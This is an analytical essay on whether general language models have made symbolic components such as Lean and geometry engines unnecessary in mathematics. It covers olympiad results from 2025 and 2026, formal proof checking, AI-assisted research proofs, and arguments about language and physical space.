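The second problem, the hardest that AlphaProof solved, asks for the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) for a certain kind of function f. The answer is two. Deep Think answered "one" in nine of its ten attempts. In the other, it found a function that gives two values but could not prove that two is the maximum. AlphaProof had needed days for its proof, and the released Deep Think was weaker than the gold-medal version. Even so, the older neurosymbolic system, which Google did not sell, did better on this problem than the Deep Think that customers could use in the summer of 2025.

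### Dean's "production model"

These results also let us check Dean's description of the olympiad entry as roughly the production model with a little more inference budget, because several systems based on Gemini 2.5 attempted the same six problems.

| System | Result on the 2025 problems | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 by its own choice | 13.3 points | Human judges for Balunovic and colleagues |
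| Deep Think as released to subscribers | About 26 points | Google |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's pipeline | Five problems solved | Huang and Yang |
| Deep Think, olympiad version | 35 points | Olympiad coordinators |

The olympiad model shared its base with a commercial product, and Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five problems with the commercial product itself, so Dean is right that the olympiad model was not a separate kind of system. But the released Deep Think scored nine points less than the olympiad version, which is the difference between bronze and gold. The "little bit more" inference budget may explain that whole gap, or the additional training may explain part of it.

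The worked solutions and general hints that Google DeepMind supplied seem to have mattered little. According to The Decoder, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without that material or any olympiad-specific instructions reached the same score. This supports Dean's position, though Ramasesh did not publish the run. The system also still had its reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, because removing hints from the instructions does not change the model's weights.

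OpenAI makes a stronger claim to generality. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computation when answering. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model was not built for the olympiad and reasoned for hours, but also that the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the preceding months. Outsiders cannot judge how much preparation this involved because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's design, its training data or the computing it used.

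A Google representative said AlphaProof had generated some of the training data for Deep Think, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Epoch AI suspects that AlphaGeometry may have contributed as well, though Google has not confirmed this. Google's model solved the geometry problem with conceptual arguments like those AlphaGeometry produces, whereas OpenAI's model converted everything to coordinates.

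Premise 2, that a single model reached gold without symbolic parts, is still true of the run itself. But if AlphaProof supplied training data, Lean helped shape the model's weights, much as AlphaGeometry's engine supplied all the geometry its network was trained on. If a model learned from a symbolic system, its success in the exam doesn't show that the laboratory could have built it without that system. How much AlphaProof's data helped is unknown. The released Deep Think could not solve the problem AlphaProof was best known for solving, so any transfer of ability was at best incomplete.

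### Why the two years are not a controlled comparison

According to Premise 3, the gain comes from the general model and its longer reasoning. An ideal test of this would change only the method. Google DeepMind has published results for two of the four conditions that such a test requires.

| | Without symbolic parts | With symbolic parts |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 models** | Gemini in ordinary language: no published score | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 points |
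| **2025 models** | Gemini Deep Think: 35 points | Deep Think with Lean or a geometry engine: no published score |

Comparing the 2024 and 2025 scores mixes the effect of removing the symbolic parts with the effect of a year's progress. Gemini may have improved enough in that year to score higher even if removing those parts hurt its performance. The only same-year evidence comes from another company, Harmonic, whose Lean-based system solved the same five problems as Gemini in 2025, so the two approaches tied on that exam.

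The conditions also changed between 2024 and 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out at the time that the difficulty of an olympiad depends heavily on its format. A team of students would do much better if its leader gave them days instead of hours, rewrote the problems in a more convenient form, let them work together, or submitted only their best solutions. The 2024 systems had extra days and rewritten problems, while the 2025 model had parallel attempts and hints. Both results are impressive, but with so many conditions changed, the difference between their scores doesn't measure any one thing.

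Six problems are also too few to show which system is better. If two equally good systems each have a 75% chance of solving any given problem, they will solve different numbers of problems almost three times out of four. The gap between four solved problems in 2024 and five in 2025 could easily be luck, even if the two exams had been equally hard.

A proper comparison would run the same language model with and without a proof checker or a geometry engine. Both versions would get the same amount of olympiad training and the same budget in dollars, since a deduction engine runs on cheaper processors than a language model. The graders would not know which version wrote each proof, so someone would first have to translate any Lean proofs into prose. To distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 70% with conventional error rates, the experimenters would need about 290 problems per version,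 or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same ones. To show that symbolic systems are also unnecessary in development, a laboratory would have to keep their output out of the training data.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) released 200 new olympiad-level problems that could be used for such an experiment, along with the models that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 olympiad.

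### The 2026 results

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July, and several companies reported perfect scores within days. The table includes official entries and informal tests, which differ greatly in how strong a conclusion they can support.

| System | Points | Tools while solving | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Yes | Olympiad organisers |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Not stated | Announced by Huawei |
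| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | None | Olympiad graders |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | None | Three models; human experts for six proofs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by Cline | 42 | None | Models |
| Claude Fable 5, run by Cline | 41 | None | Models |
| Kimi K3, run by Cline | 35 | None | Models |

RedNote earned the first perfect score by a language model through the official process. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said that human intervention was forbidden. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Huawei announced the same score for Celia, which The Standard calls an "AI system", a term that could describe almost any design.

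*Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports, from RedNote's own account, that the company built a scaffold around a branch of its model to achieve its olympiad result. The scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Most coverage treated the result as the work of one model. RedNote later released a different checkpoint to the public, without the scaffold. Until it is clear whether the tools included a proof checker, this result, the best-certified perfect score of 2026, cannot be used as evidence for or against the claim that one model can replace neurosymbolic systems.

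NVIDIA's lower score is more useful because the company published almost everything about it. Moshkov and colleagues trained two specialised versions of a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one on about 415,000 examples of another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the other with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. All three models worked together in ordinary language, without a formal prover, other tools or internet access.

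For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs and had two of the versions judge each proof eight times. It accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised the most promising proofs for up to eight rounds and ranked the finalists using a separate set of 48 judgments. Official graders gave the results full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30 against a gold cutoff of 29.

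The system found its four correct proofs in the first 76 minutes. It used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours in total. More time helped little. After eight and a half hours it found a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians thought was worth four points, but it made no further progress on Problem 3. In development, adding a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts barely helped. This is another sign that longer reasoning helps only up to a limit set by the model's weights.

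Nemotron is the clearest case of an officially graded gold without symbolic parts, but it consists of three sets of weights, two of which NVIDIA had trained for olympiad proofs. It therefore supports premise 2, on symbolic parts, better than it supports Dean's view that nobody needs a specialised model any more.

### Claude Opus 5

The best evidence for that is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose commercial model. Anthropic gave the model each problem, told it to write a rigorous proof, and provided no scaffold or tools. Each answer could be up to 256,000 tokens long. The model's training data ended in May, two months before the contest, so it could not have seen the problems.

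Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, 24 in all. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two earlier versions of Claude, graded them using marking schemes. A solution passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Another model had written the marking schemes, which Anthropic checked against published solutions. One solution came from a retry at a lower effort setting, after Opus 5 ran out of space.

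Human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7. Anthropic had decided beforehand to show them the first solution in each set, so it could not pick the best. The perfect score of 42 is the sum of these six grades. Only the panel approved the other 18 solutions, and two of its members came from the company being tested. No olympiad official graded any of them.

Human graders found all six proofs they checked correct, which is encouraging, but six is too few to establish how reliable the panel was. If only 60% of the proofs the panel accepted were correct, a random six would all be correct about 5% of the time. However, the human grades cover the two hardest problems, where model graders are most likely to be wrong. These grades are good evidence for the narrow claim that one model can solve an entire olympiad with a single answer per problem.

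It also supports the strictest version of the single-model claim, that a model can solve these problems in one uninterrupted chain of thought. There was little evidence for that version in 2025. Opus 5 apparently needs no scaffold for problems of this kind, which fits Kilpatrick's prediction.

### Cheap runs and model graders

Informal tests in 2026 mostly gave similar results, at surprisingly low prices. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, reports a test of eight models on the six problems. The models' only tool was for submitting an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 for $3.23, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 35 for $5.13. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small, cheap model, scored 30 for 12 cents.

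These scores somewhat overstate how well the models did. Cline ran each model several times, kept its best score on each problem, and listed the price of only the best run. Two language models graded the proofs, with a third to settle disagreements. They had correct solutions to compare with, which helps, but model graders can give too much credit to partly correct proofs. For example, both the internal checker in NVIDIA's system and a separate jury of models put the system's total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share.

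An error of that size would not matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, which other groups have also found to get full marks. But DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared the gold cutoff by only one point, and nine of its 30 points came from partial credit on three problems, so its 12-cent result may well merit silver instead of gold.

Scores also depended on the scaffold, except for the strongest models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models in their own companies' coding agents and in AutoFyn, a scaffold that is the same for every model. Each proof earned either 7 points or nothing. Other frontier models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its own company's agent and 32 in AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points with AutoFyn. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with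 either scaffold.

GLM 5.2's gain of more than 11 points, with no change to its weights, is larger than the 7 points between Google's 2024 and 2025 entries. Kimi K3 similarly scored 35 in Cline's test, but *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks for it in a scaffold with separate sessions for solving and reviewing. The paper found the same on that year's physics and informatics olympiads. Lecourrier.vn's *Pour la première fois, des IA obtiennent 100% au plus prestigieux concours* (2026) mentions another perfect run of Kimi K3, by the investor Deedy Das. A single olympiad score therefore depends on the scaffold and the number of attempts as well as the model, so the older comparisons between years deserve even less weight than they seemed to.

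### Which doubts remain

The 2026 runs settle some of the doubts about 2025. Several models on sale can solve most or all of an olympiad for a few dollars, so nobody has to rely on a laboratory's claims about an unreleased model. The strongest models of 2026 solved all six problems, including two on which the median contestant scored zero, so the objection that the 2025 exam happened to suit the models is now much weaker. A general model such as Opus 5 solved all six without olympiad hints, a collection of worked solutions or a second model to check its work.

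Premise 2 therefore holds for olympiad problems. Premise 3 is better supported than before, because Opus 5 had no scaffold that could have caused its success. But longer reasoning is only part of the explanation, since the weaker models could have thousands of attempts or a better scaffold and still fail Problem 3. They differ from Opus 5 mostly in their weights. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only as a mixture of public, private and synthetic material, which could include proofs that a proof checker had verified. The finished model can take the exam without symbolic systems, but outsiders still do not know whether a laboratory can train such a model without them.

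The olympiad is also becoming less useful for comparing the two approaches. Das reported full marks, 42 out of 42, for a system from Axiom Math that works in Lean and for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When both kinds of system get a perfect score, the exam can no longer be used to tell which is better. They still differ in price, speed and reliability, and they could be compared on harder problems.

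### What a contest measures

Even a perfect olympiad score covers a narrow range of work, because the wording of each problem contains everything a solver needs. The problem about Matilda's tiles, for example, involves shapes on a surface, but they are exact rectangles on an exact grid, so words can describe them completely. The solver doesn't have to estimate the tiles' size from a photograph or guess whether one will slip. A model that solves the problem has reasoned about space in some sense, but only after a person had turned the space into mathematics.

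Contestants also know that a short solution exists and that it uses no advanced theory, so a solver who has filled ten pages with calculations can infer that there is a better way and start again. In research, the statement may be false, or true but impossible to prove with known methods, and long calculations are sometimes necessary.

Just after the 2025 results, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that good research takes months or years, and he listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the probable obstacles for AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some of these might be solved soon. Much of his caution is now out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture,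 which he had found using Claude Fable 5. So the skills that olympiads measure carry over to at least some research.

That progress has changed how people test these systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Because the problems were unsolved, a model cannot have memorised the answers, and any solution it finds is new mathematics. But open problems have no official solution or marking scheme, and a panel of experts cannot check every long proof that a model produces, so the benchmark accepts only formal proofs, which a computer can check.

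## What symbolic tools still do in mathematics

Language models can now find proofs without a symbolic engine, even for some of the most famous open problems. Mathematicians still use symbolic programs for long calculations and to check finished proofs. An olympiad hardly tests either use, because its calculations are short and expert graders check the proofs. Premise 4, that what holds for olympiad problems also holds for the other work symbolic systems do, is therefore well supported for finding proofs but much weaker for the rest.

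### Finding, calculating and certifying

Producing a reliable proof involves three jobs: finding the argument, carrying out its exact steps (such as solving a set of equations) and certifying that the result is correct. Systems divide these jobs differently.

| System | Finding the proof | Exact steps | Certifying the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Network and engine | Engine | Engine |
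| AlphaProof | Network and search program | Network and Lean's tactics | Lean |
| Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 olympiad | Model | Model | Human experts and other models |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system | Model | Model and code it could run | Lean |

The 2024 systems used a program to certify their proofs. The plain-language models that replaced them at the olympiad did not take over that job. Some check their own drafts, but a separate grader always decided whether the final proof was right. Grading is manageable for six problems a year with published solutions, but research is harder to grade. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the company's attempts at ten research-level problems from First Proof, acknowledges that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review".

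### How a proof checker works

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object fits the description. A minimal example, adapted from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), turns an equation round:

```
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) :
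    n = m := h.symm
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, m and n, and an assumption, h, that m = n. The second line states the claim, n = m, and supplies the proof, `h.symm`, which is the assumption with its sides swapped. Lean infers that `h.symm` has the type n = m, which matches the claim, so it accepts the proof. If the proof were `h`, Lean would reject it, because `h` proves m = n, not n = m.

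Longer proofs mostly consist of tactics. Every tactic must produce a proof object of the same kind as `h.symm`, which a small program called the kernel checks against a fixed set of rules. A mistake by a language model or a bug in a tactic can waste time, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false step. An author can write `sorry` in place of an unproved step, and Lean will flag the theorem as unfinished.

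This guarantee differs in kind from a model's confidence in its own proof. Even a model that accepts only one in a thousand wrong proofs will accept about 1,000 of a million wrong attempts at a hard theorem, while a correct kernel will accept none, however persuasive they look. A proof checker is therefore much more valuable to thousands of agents working for days than to one contestant with six problems.

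The kernel is also human-written, so it could contain a bug. But it is small enough for experts to read, and independently written kernels can recheck the same proof. By contrast, two copies of one language model tend to miss the same errors.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what a mathematician meant. Small translation errors can matter a lot. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. An impossible assumption is worse. If a translator mistakenly requires a natural number n to be less than 0, Lean will accept a proof that n = 7, because no such n exists to be a counterexample. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*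 points out that a person still has to check that each formal statement is the intended conjecture.

Separating the statement from the proof makes this check much shorter. AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, writes one file with the formal statement and another with the complete proof, as *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) explains. Kenny Lau of Axiom Math adds, in an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), that a checking program confirms that the second file proves the theorem left open in the first and has not changed any definitions. A mathematician then needs to read only the statement and its definitions.

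Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, they argue that faithful automatic translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. They also report that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match its written proof.

The general result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but mathematicians only need particular statements translated correctly, and they can read those. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof is a more practical concern. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem by itself, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the steps in the written proof.

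### The systems that kept Lean

Several teams kept using Lean after Google dropped it from its olympiad entry. In *Seed-Prover* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance present a language model that writes whole proofs in Lean. It proves lemmas first and uses Lean's feedback to revise its attempts. A separate engine handles geometry. Human experts translated the 2025 olympiad problems into formal statements during the contest. By the deadline, the system had fully solved four problems and earned 30 points, a silver-medal score. It solved a fifth problem afterwards. It also proved 121 of 155 past olympiad problems.

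Harmonic's system, Aristotle, similarly combines a search program for Lean proofs, a language model that plans in ordinary language and turns its plan into lemmas, and a geometry solver (Achim, Best and colleagues, *Aristotle*, 2025). Researchers have also used it outside contests, to verify a method for multiplying large numbers (*Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points*, 2026). Aristotle tries to prove the unproved lemmas in a piece of Lean code without changing the rest. It wrote a significant part of the final proof, while GPT-5 helped find useful lemmas in Lean's library.

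AxiomProver can start from a statement in ordinary language, so people don't have to translate it into formal language first. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved a new theorem in number theory given only such a statement.

The systems with and without Lean did about equally well. In 2025, Aristotle, Seed-Prover (with its extra time) and the plain-language models from Google and OpenAI all solved the same five problems and failed on the remaining one, about Matilda's tiles. In 2026, several plain-language models got full marks. Axiom Math's system did too, according to Deedy Das.

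These ties suggest that Lean makes little difference to finding olympiad proofs. All of these systems rely on a language model for ideas, and the problem they all missed needed an unusual one. Lean can reject a faulty proof that Matilda needs 4,048 tiles, but the language model has to come up with the pinwheel arrangement. Equal scores may understate what the Lean systems achieved, since a formal proof has to spell out steps that a human grader would accept as obvious. The ties also don't show whether certification is useful, because a correct proof earns 7 points whether or not a computer has checked it.

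General-purpose models are also becoming more useful in systems that still use Lean. A few years ago, they often needed extra training to write Lean well. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that recent models have significantly narrowed this gap. It also warns that specialised provers can quickly become impractical because new versions of Lean and its library come out so often.

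*LeanMarathon* (2026) compares Aristotle with its own system of agents on turning two research papers into Lean. Aristotle spent more than 40 hours on one paper and produced 751 lines, with a `sorry` at each of the two deepest steps. After more than 24 hours on the other, it had produced only a 24-line file with its single theorem unproved. LeanMarathon completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and two papers are a small sample.

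AxiomProver, from a company that specialises in formal proof, still leads lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 hard problems solved. Dean's preference for general models may turn out to be right for writing proofs, but even then Lean would check them.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

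An internal language model found the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company ran many copies of the model as agents, in groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored version of the internet. The official problem has four versions. Two require a proof that flows stay smooth, and two require a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups.

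Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130 billion tokens.

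A language model took over the job of finding the proof, without anyone writing a fluid-dynamics engine for this work. People steered the search, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version along the way, so it was not strictly a single model.

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and getting it through the checker, which added less than a fifth to the time. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Just after the 2025 olympiad, a Lean user in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) had predicted that connecting a model as strong as OpenAI's to Lean would essentially let AI start doing mathematical research by itself. The prediction was roughly right, although OpenAI describes the Lean work as a separate stage after the discovery.

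It is less clear how much the agents needed exact calculation by other programs. OpenAI calls the proof analytical and does not report what the agents used code for. Calculation plays a more obvious part in a November proof by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who used AI heavily to prove that a flow can break down even without an outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that it can be converted into an exact one.

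A much simpler problem shows how an approximate calculation can lead to an exact result. A computer can confirm that 1.414² is less than 2 and that 1.415² is more than 2. Since x² changes continuously, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 has a square of exactly 2, by the intermediate value theorem. Calculations for a fluid involve far more numbers, so the sensible choice is still to have the model write a program.

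### A Fourier bound and an exotic sphere

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of results from its internal model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so a search with 10,000 agents is far from typical.

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results but not all, and it does not treat the model's confidence as a substitute for a formal check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

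One of the October results concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard fast algorithm takes about N log N operations for N samples, and the internal model found a way to use slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI gave the minimum possible number, about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this minimum applies to linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and omits some smaller factors. For about a million samples, log N (in base 2) is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but the omitted factors could cancel much of this reduction in practice.

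This result shows why running code cannot replace checking a proof. An engineer could test whether particular circuits work with so few operations. But the result also rules out any substantially better circuit, and no number of tests can establish that, because it covers every possible circuit, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI published a 41-page paper with a Lean proof, and an outsider rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof within a week. Rechecking it takes a computer and the published files, but does not require understanding the argument.

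In December, the internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are topologically the same if their points can be paired off continuously in both directions, and smoothly the same if the pairing can also be made smooth in both directions. The conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as the sphere.

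The function y = x³ shows how a pairing can pass the first test and fail the second. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. The number line is still smoothly the same as itself, because the pairing y = x passes both tests. Disproving the conjecture therefore requires ruling out every smooth pairing. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same.

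The lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a theory of knots and links. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. It establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many exist, but the formal theorem doesn't cover that.

Kim Morrison is a mathematician who helped invent a technique behind the lead paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was excited to see the technique succeed but joked that this route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison started a formal version and invited others to use their AIs to work on it. An outside audit by Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), lists as its first question whether the Lean statement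 matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions.

Even a certified proof can leave mathematicians with little idea of why a theorem is true. Tao ranked three results from November by how well people had "digested" them. One, a proof that the flow of a fluid without viscosity or an outside force can break down, came with a readable paper. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper paper. Alpöge's proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to the prime numbers, existed only as an enormous Lean file, also written with an internal AI model, and mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy. AxiomProver's proof about primes looked little like the account in the published paper. People learn more easily from proofs in ordinary language, so formal checking has not made those proofs redundant.

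### Is a model that runs code neurosymbolic?

Gary Marcus sees the use of such tools as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that a language model that writes and runs Python code is itself neurosymbolic. Code contains explicit variables and operations on them, which he has long said minds need, and the interpreter carries out those operations exactly. On this view, companies have been adding symbolic tools while crediting larger networks.

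Marcus is right that a model is neurosymbolic when it relies on an interpreter for its answer, since the network and a symbolic program then share the work. OpenAI's whole procedure for the Navier–Stokes problem also counts, because Lean certified the result. But his argument doesn't cover every recent success, since Claude Opus 5 solved the 2026 olympiad without running any code.

Defenders of the single model can reply that these tools are general and that the model chooses when to use them. AlphaGeometry's designers wrote its geometry rules and fixed in advance what the engine would do, whereas a model with a Python interpreter chooses whether to calculate, what to calculate and how to use the answer. This setup still runs a symbolic program, but it has no specialised reasoner. Tay can easily accept this, since he expects models to call tools for some jobs. It fits less well with Dean's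 remark that separate symbolic components never made sense to him, unless he was talking only about how a system reasons and not about the tools it uses.

Much of the dispute comes from treating "hand-built" and "symbolic" as if they meant the same thing.

| Component | Symbolic? | Hand-built for one domain? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's deduction rules | Yes | Yes |
| Lean's library, Mathlib | Yes | Partly: people wrote it, but it covers many fields of mathematics |
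| Lean's kernel | Yes | No |
| Python interpreter | Yes | No |
| A program the model writes for one problem | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA's olympiad versions of Nemotron | No | Partly: people chose specialised training, but the skills are learned |

Marcus defends symbolic components, while Tay's complaint about endless engines concerns hand-built ones, so both can be right about the same system. They would still disagree about how much a model loses without its tools. Running the same model on research problems with and without code could measure that loss, but OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work includes no such comparison.

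Mathlib, Lean's library, is a difficult case for Tay's side because people spent years writing the definitions and theorems that formal proofs now build on. But language models are starting to do this work too. AxiomProver's proof about primes is about 3,500 lines long, and more than 1,000 of those lines prove the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that the argument needed. As models write more of these foundations, a smaller share of Mathlib could be hand-built, though the library would still be symbolic.

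## The argument that language cannot adequately describe physical space

The olympiad and research problems discussed so far were given to the models in words or symbols. Premise 5 extends the argument to the physical world, where nobody has written the problem down. The best-known objection comes from researchers in computer vision and robotics, who think language is poorly suited to describing space. If they are right, a model built on language will handle space badly however long it reasons, and a perfect olympiad score is little evidence of what it could do in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

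### The objection

In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark", eloquent but without experience of what they describe. In *After LLMs* (2025), a Latent Space interview with her and Justin Johnson, she illustrates what they lack with the example of picking up a mug. She has to see the mug and its surroundings, open her hand to match its shape, and touch it in the right place. Johnson adds that people can describe such an action, but that words are "a very lossy channel" for it. He thinks language models have jumped straight to the most abstract kind of reasoning and may have lost something by doing so.

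The disagreement is partly about primitives, the basic units from which someone builds a description. A language model's primitives are tokens, and a geometry proof uses points, lines, circles and a few relations between them. Li and Johnson's company, World Labs, makes Marble, which turns text or images into three-dimensional scenes. Marble's primitives are Gaussian splats, tiny semitransparent particles with a position and an orientation. Johnson doesn't think splats are fundamental. Another World Labs model, RTFM, already generates one video frame at a time, and he can imagine later systems whose basic unit is a token that stands for a chunk of space.

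Li and Johnson do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on three claims:

- Language is a one-dimensional sequence that people make.
- Physical space has geometry, dynamics and physics that words leave out.
- A model built on words inherits the loss.

The first claim is that language comes from human minds, while the world obeys gravity and other laws whether or not anyone describes it. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) states the second claim most strongly, describing language as an abstraction of the world and pixels as a projection of it, but adding that "geometry, physics, and dynamics are the world itself".

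World Labs sells the alternative it recommends. Its *Research & Insights* page dates Li's essay to 10 November 2025 and Marble's general release to two days later. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) reports that Li and other founders are also attracting investment for world models, which predict or generate an environment's state or appearance, including how it changes in response to actions. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and some academics agree with its conclusion, but they are a reason to check how much the argument establishes.

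Li claims too much for some of her examples. She writes that text alone cannot capture what Eratosthenes did when he worked out the size of the Earth from shadows. He had to measure a shadow, but the rest of his reasoning can be put in a sentence: the sun's angle differed by about 7 degrees between two cities, which is about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between them. The discovery of DNA's structure is a better example, because James Watson and Francis Crick moved metal plates and wire around until the pieces fitted. That process is hard to describe in words, although the finished structure is easy to write down as a list of atomic positions.

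### How long it takes to describe a room

A rough calculation shows that the objection is partly right. Suppose a room is a cube 5 m on each side and we want to locate a point in it to the nearest centimetre. Each of the point's three coordinates has 500 possible values. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so specifying one coordinate takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and specifying all three takes about 27. A modest scan of the room's surfaces might contain 10,000 points, or about 270,000 bits.

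People speak at about 39 bits per second, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). The researchers recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, counting a syllable as less informative if the one before it made it easy to predict. Fast languages such as Spanish carry less information per syllable, so all 17 had roughly the same rate. At 39 bits per second, reading out the scan would take nearly two hours.

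Video makes the contrast look even larger. A Latent Space host calculated that someone who talked for 24 hours would produce about 215,000 tokens, counting one per word. World Labs estimates that generating interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second would take more than 100,000 tokens per second with a naive use of current methods. A full day of talking would then produce about as many tokens as two seconds of video. But the two kinds of token are not equivalent. Most of a video is repetitive, and a camera pointed at a blank wall produces as many pixels as one pointed at a busy street.

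The two-hour figure also depends on treating the 10,000 points as unrelated. If they all lie on a flat rectangular tabletop, we can instead give the position of one corner (27 bits), the lengths of two sides (9 bits each) and three angles (about 10 bits each). That makes 75 bits, or about two seconds of speech. A crumpled towel has no such short description. How badly language does therefore depends on how regular the scene is, and real rooms contain both regular and irregular objects.

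A slow channel can still carry the whole message, and a language model does not have to receive it at the speed of speech. The scan can be written as 30,000 three-digit coordinates. If each number and separator takes one token, that is 60,000 tokens, a few per cent of the longest input that Dean says current models can take. Recording the points to the millimetre instead of the centimetre adds only about 10 bits per point.

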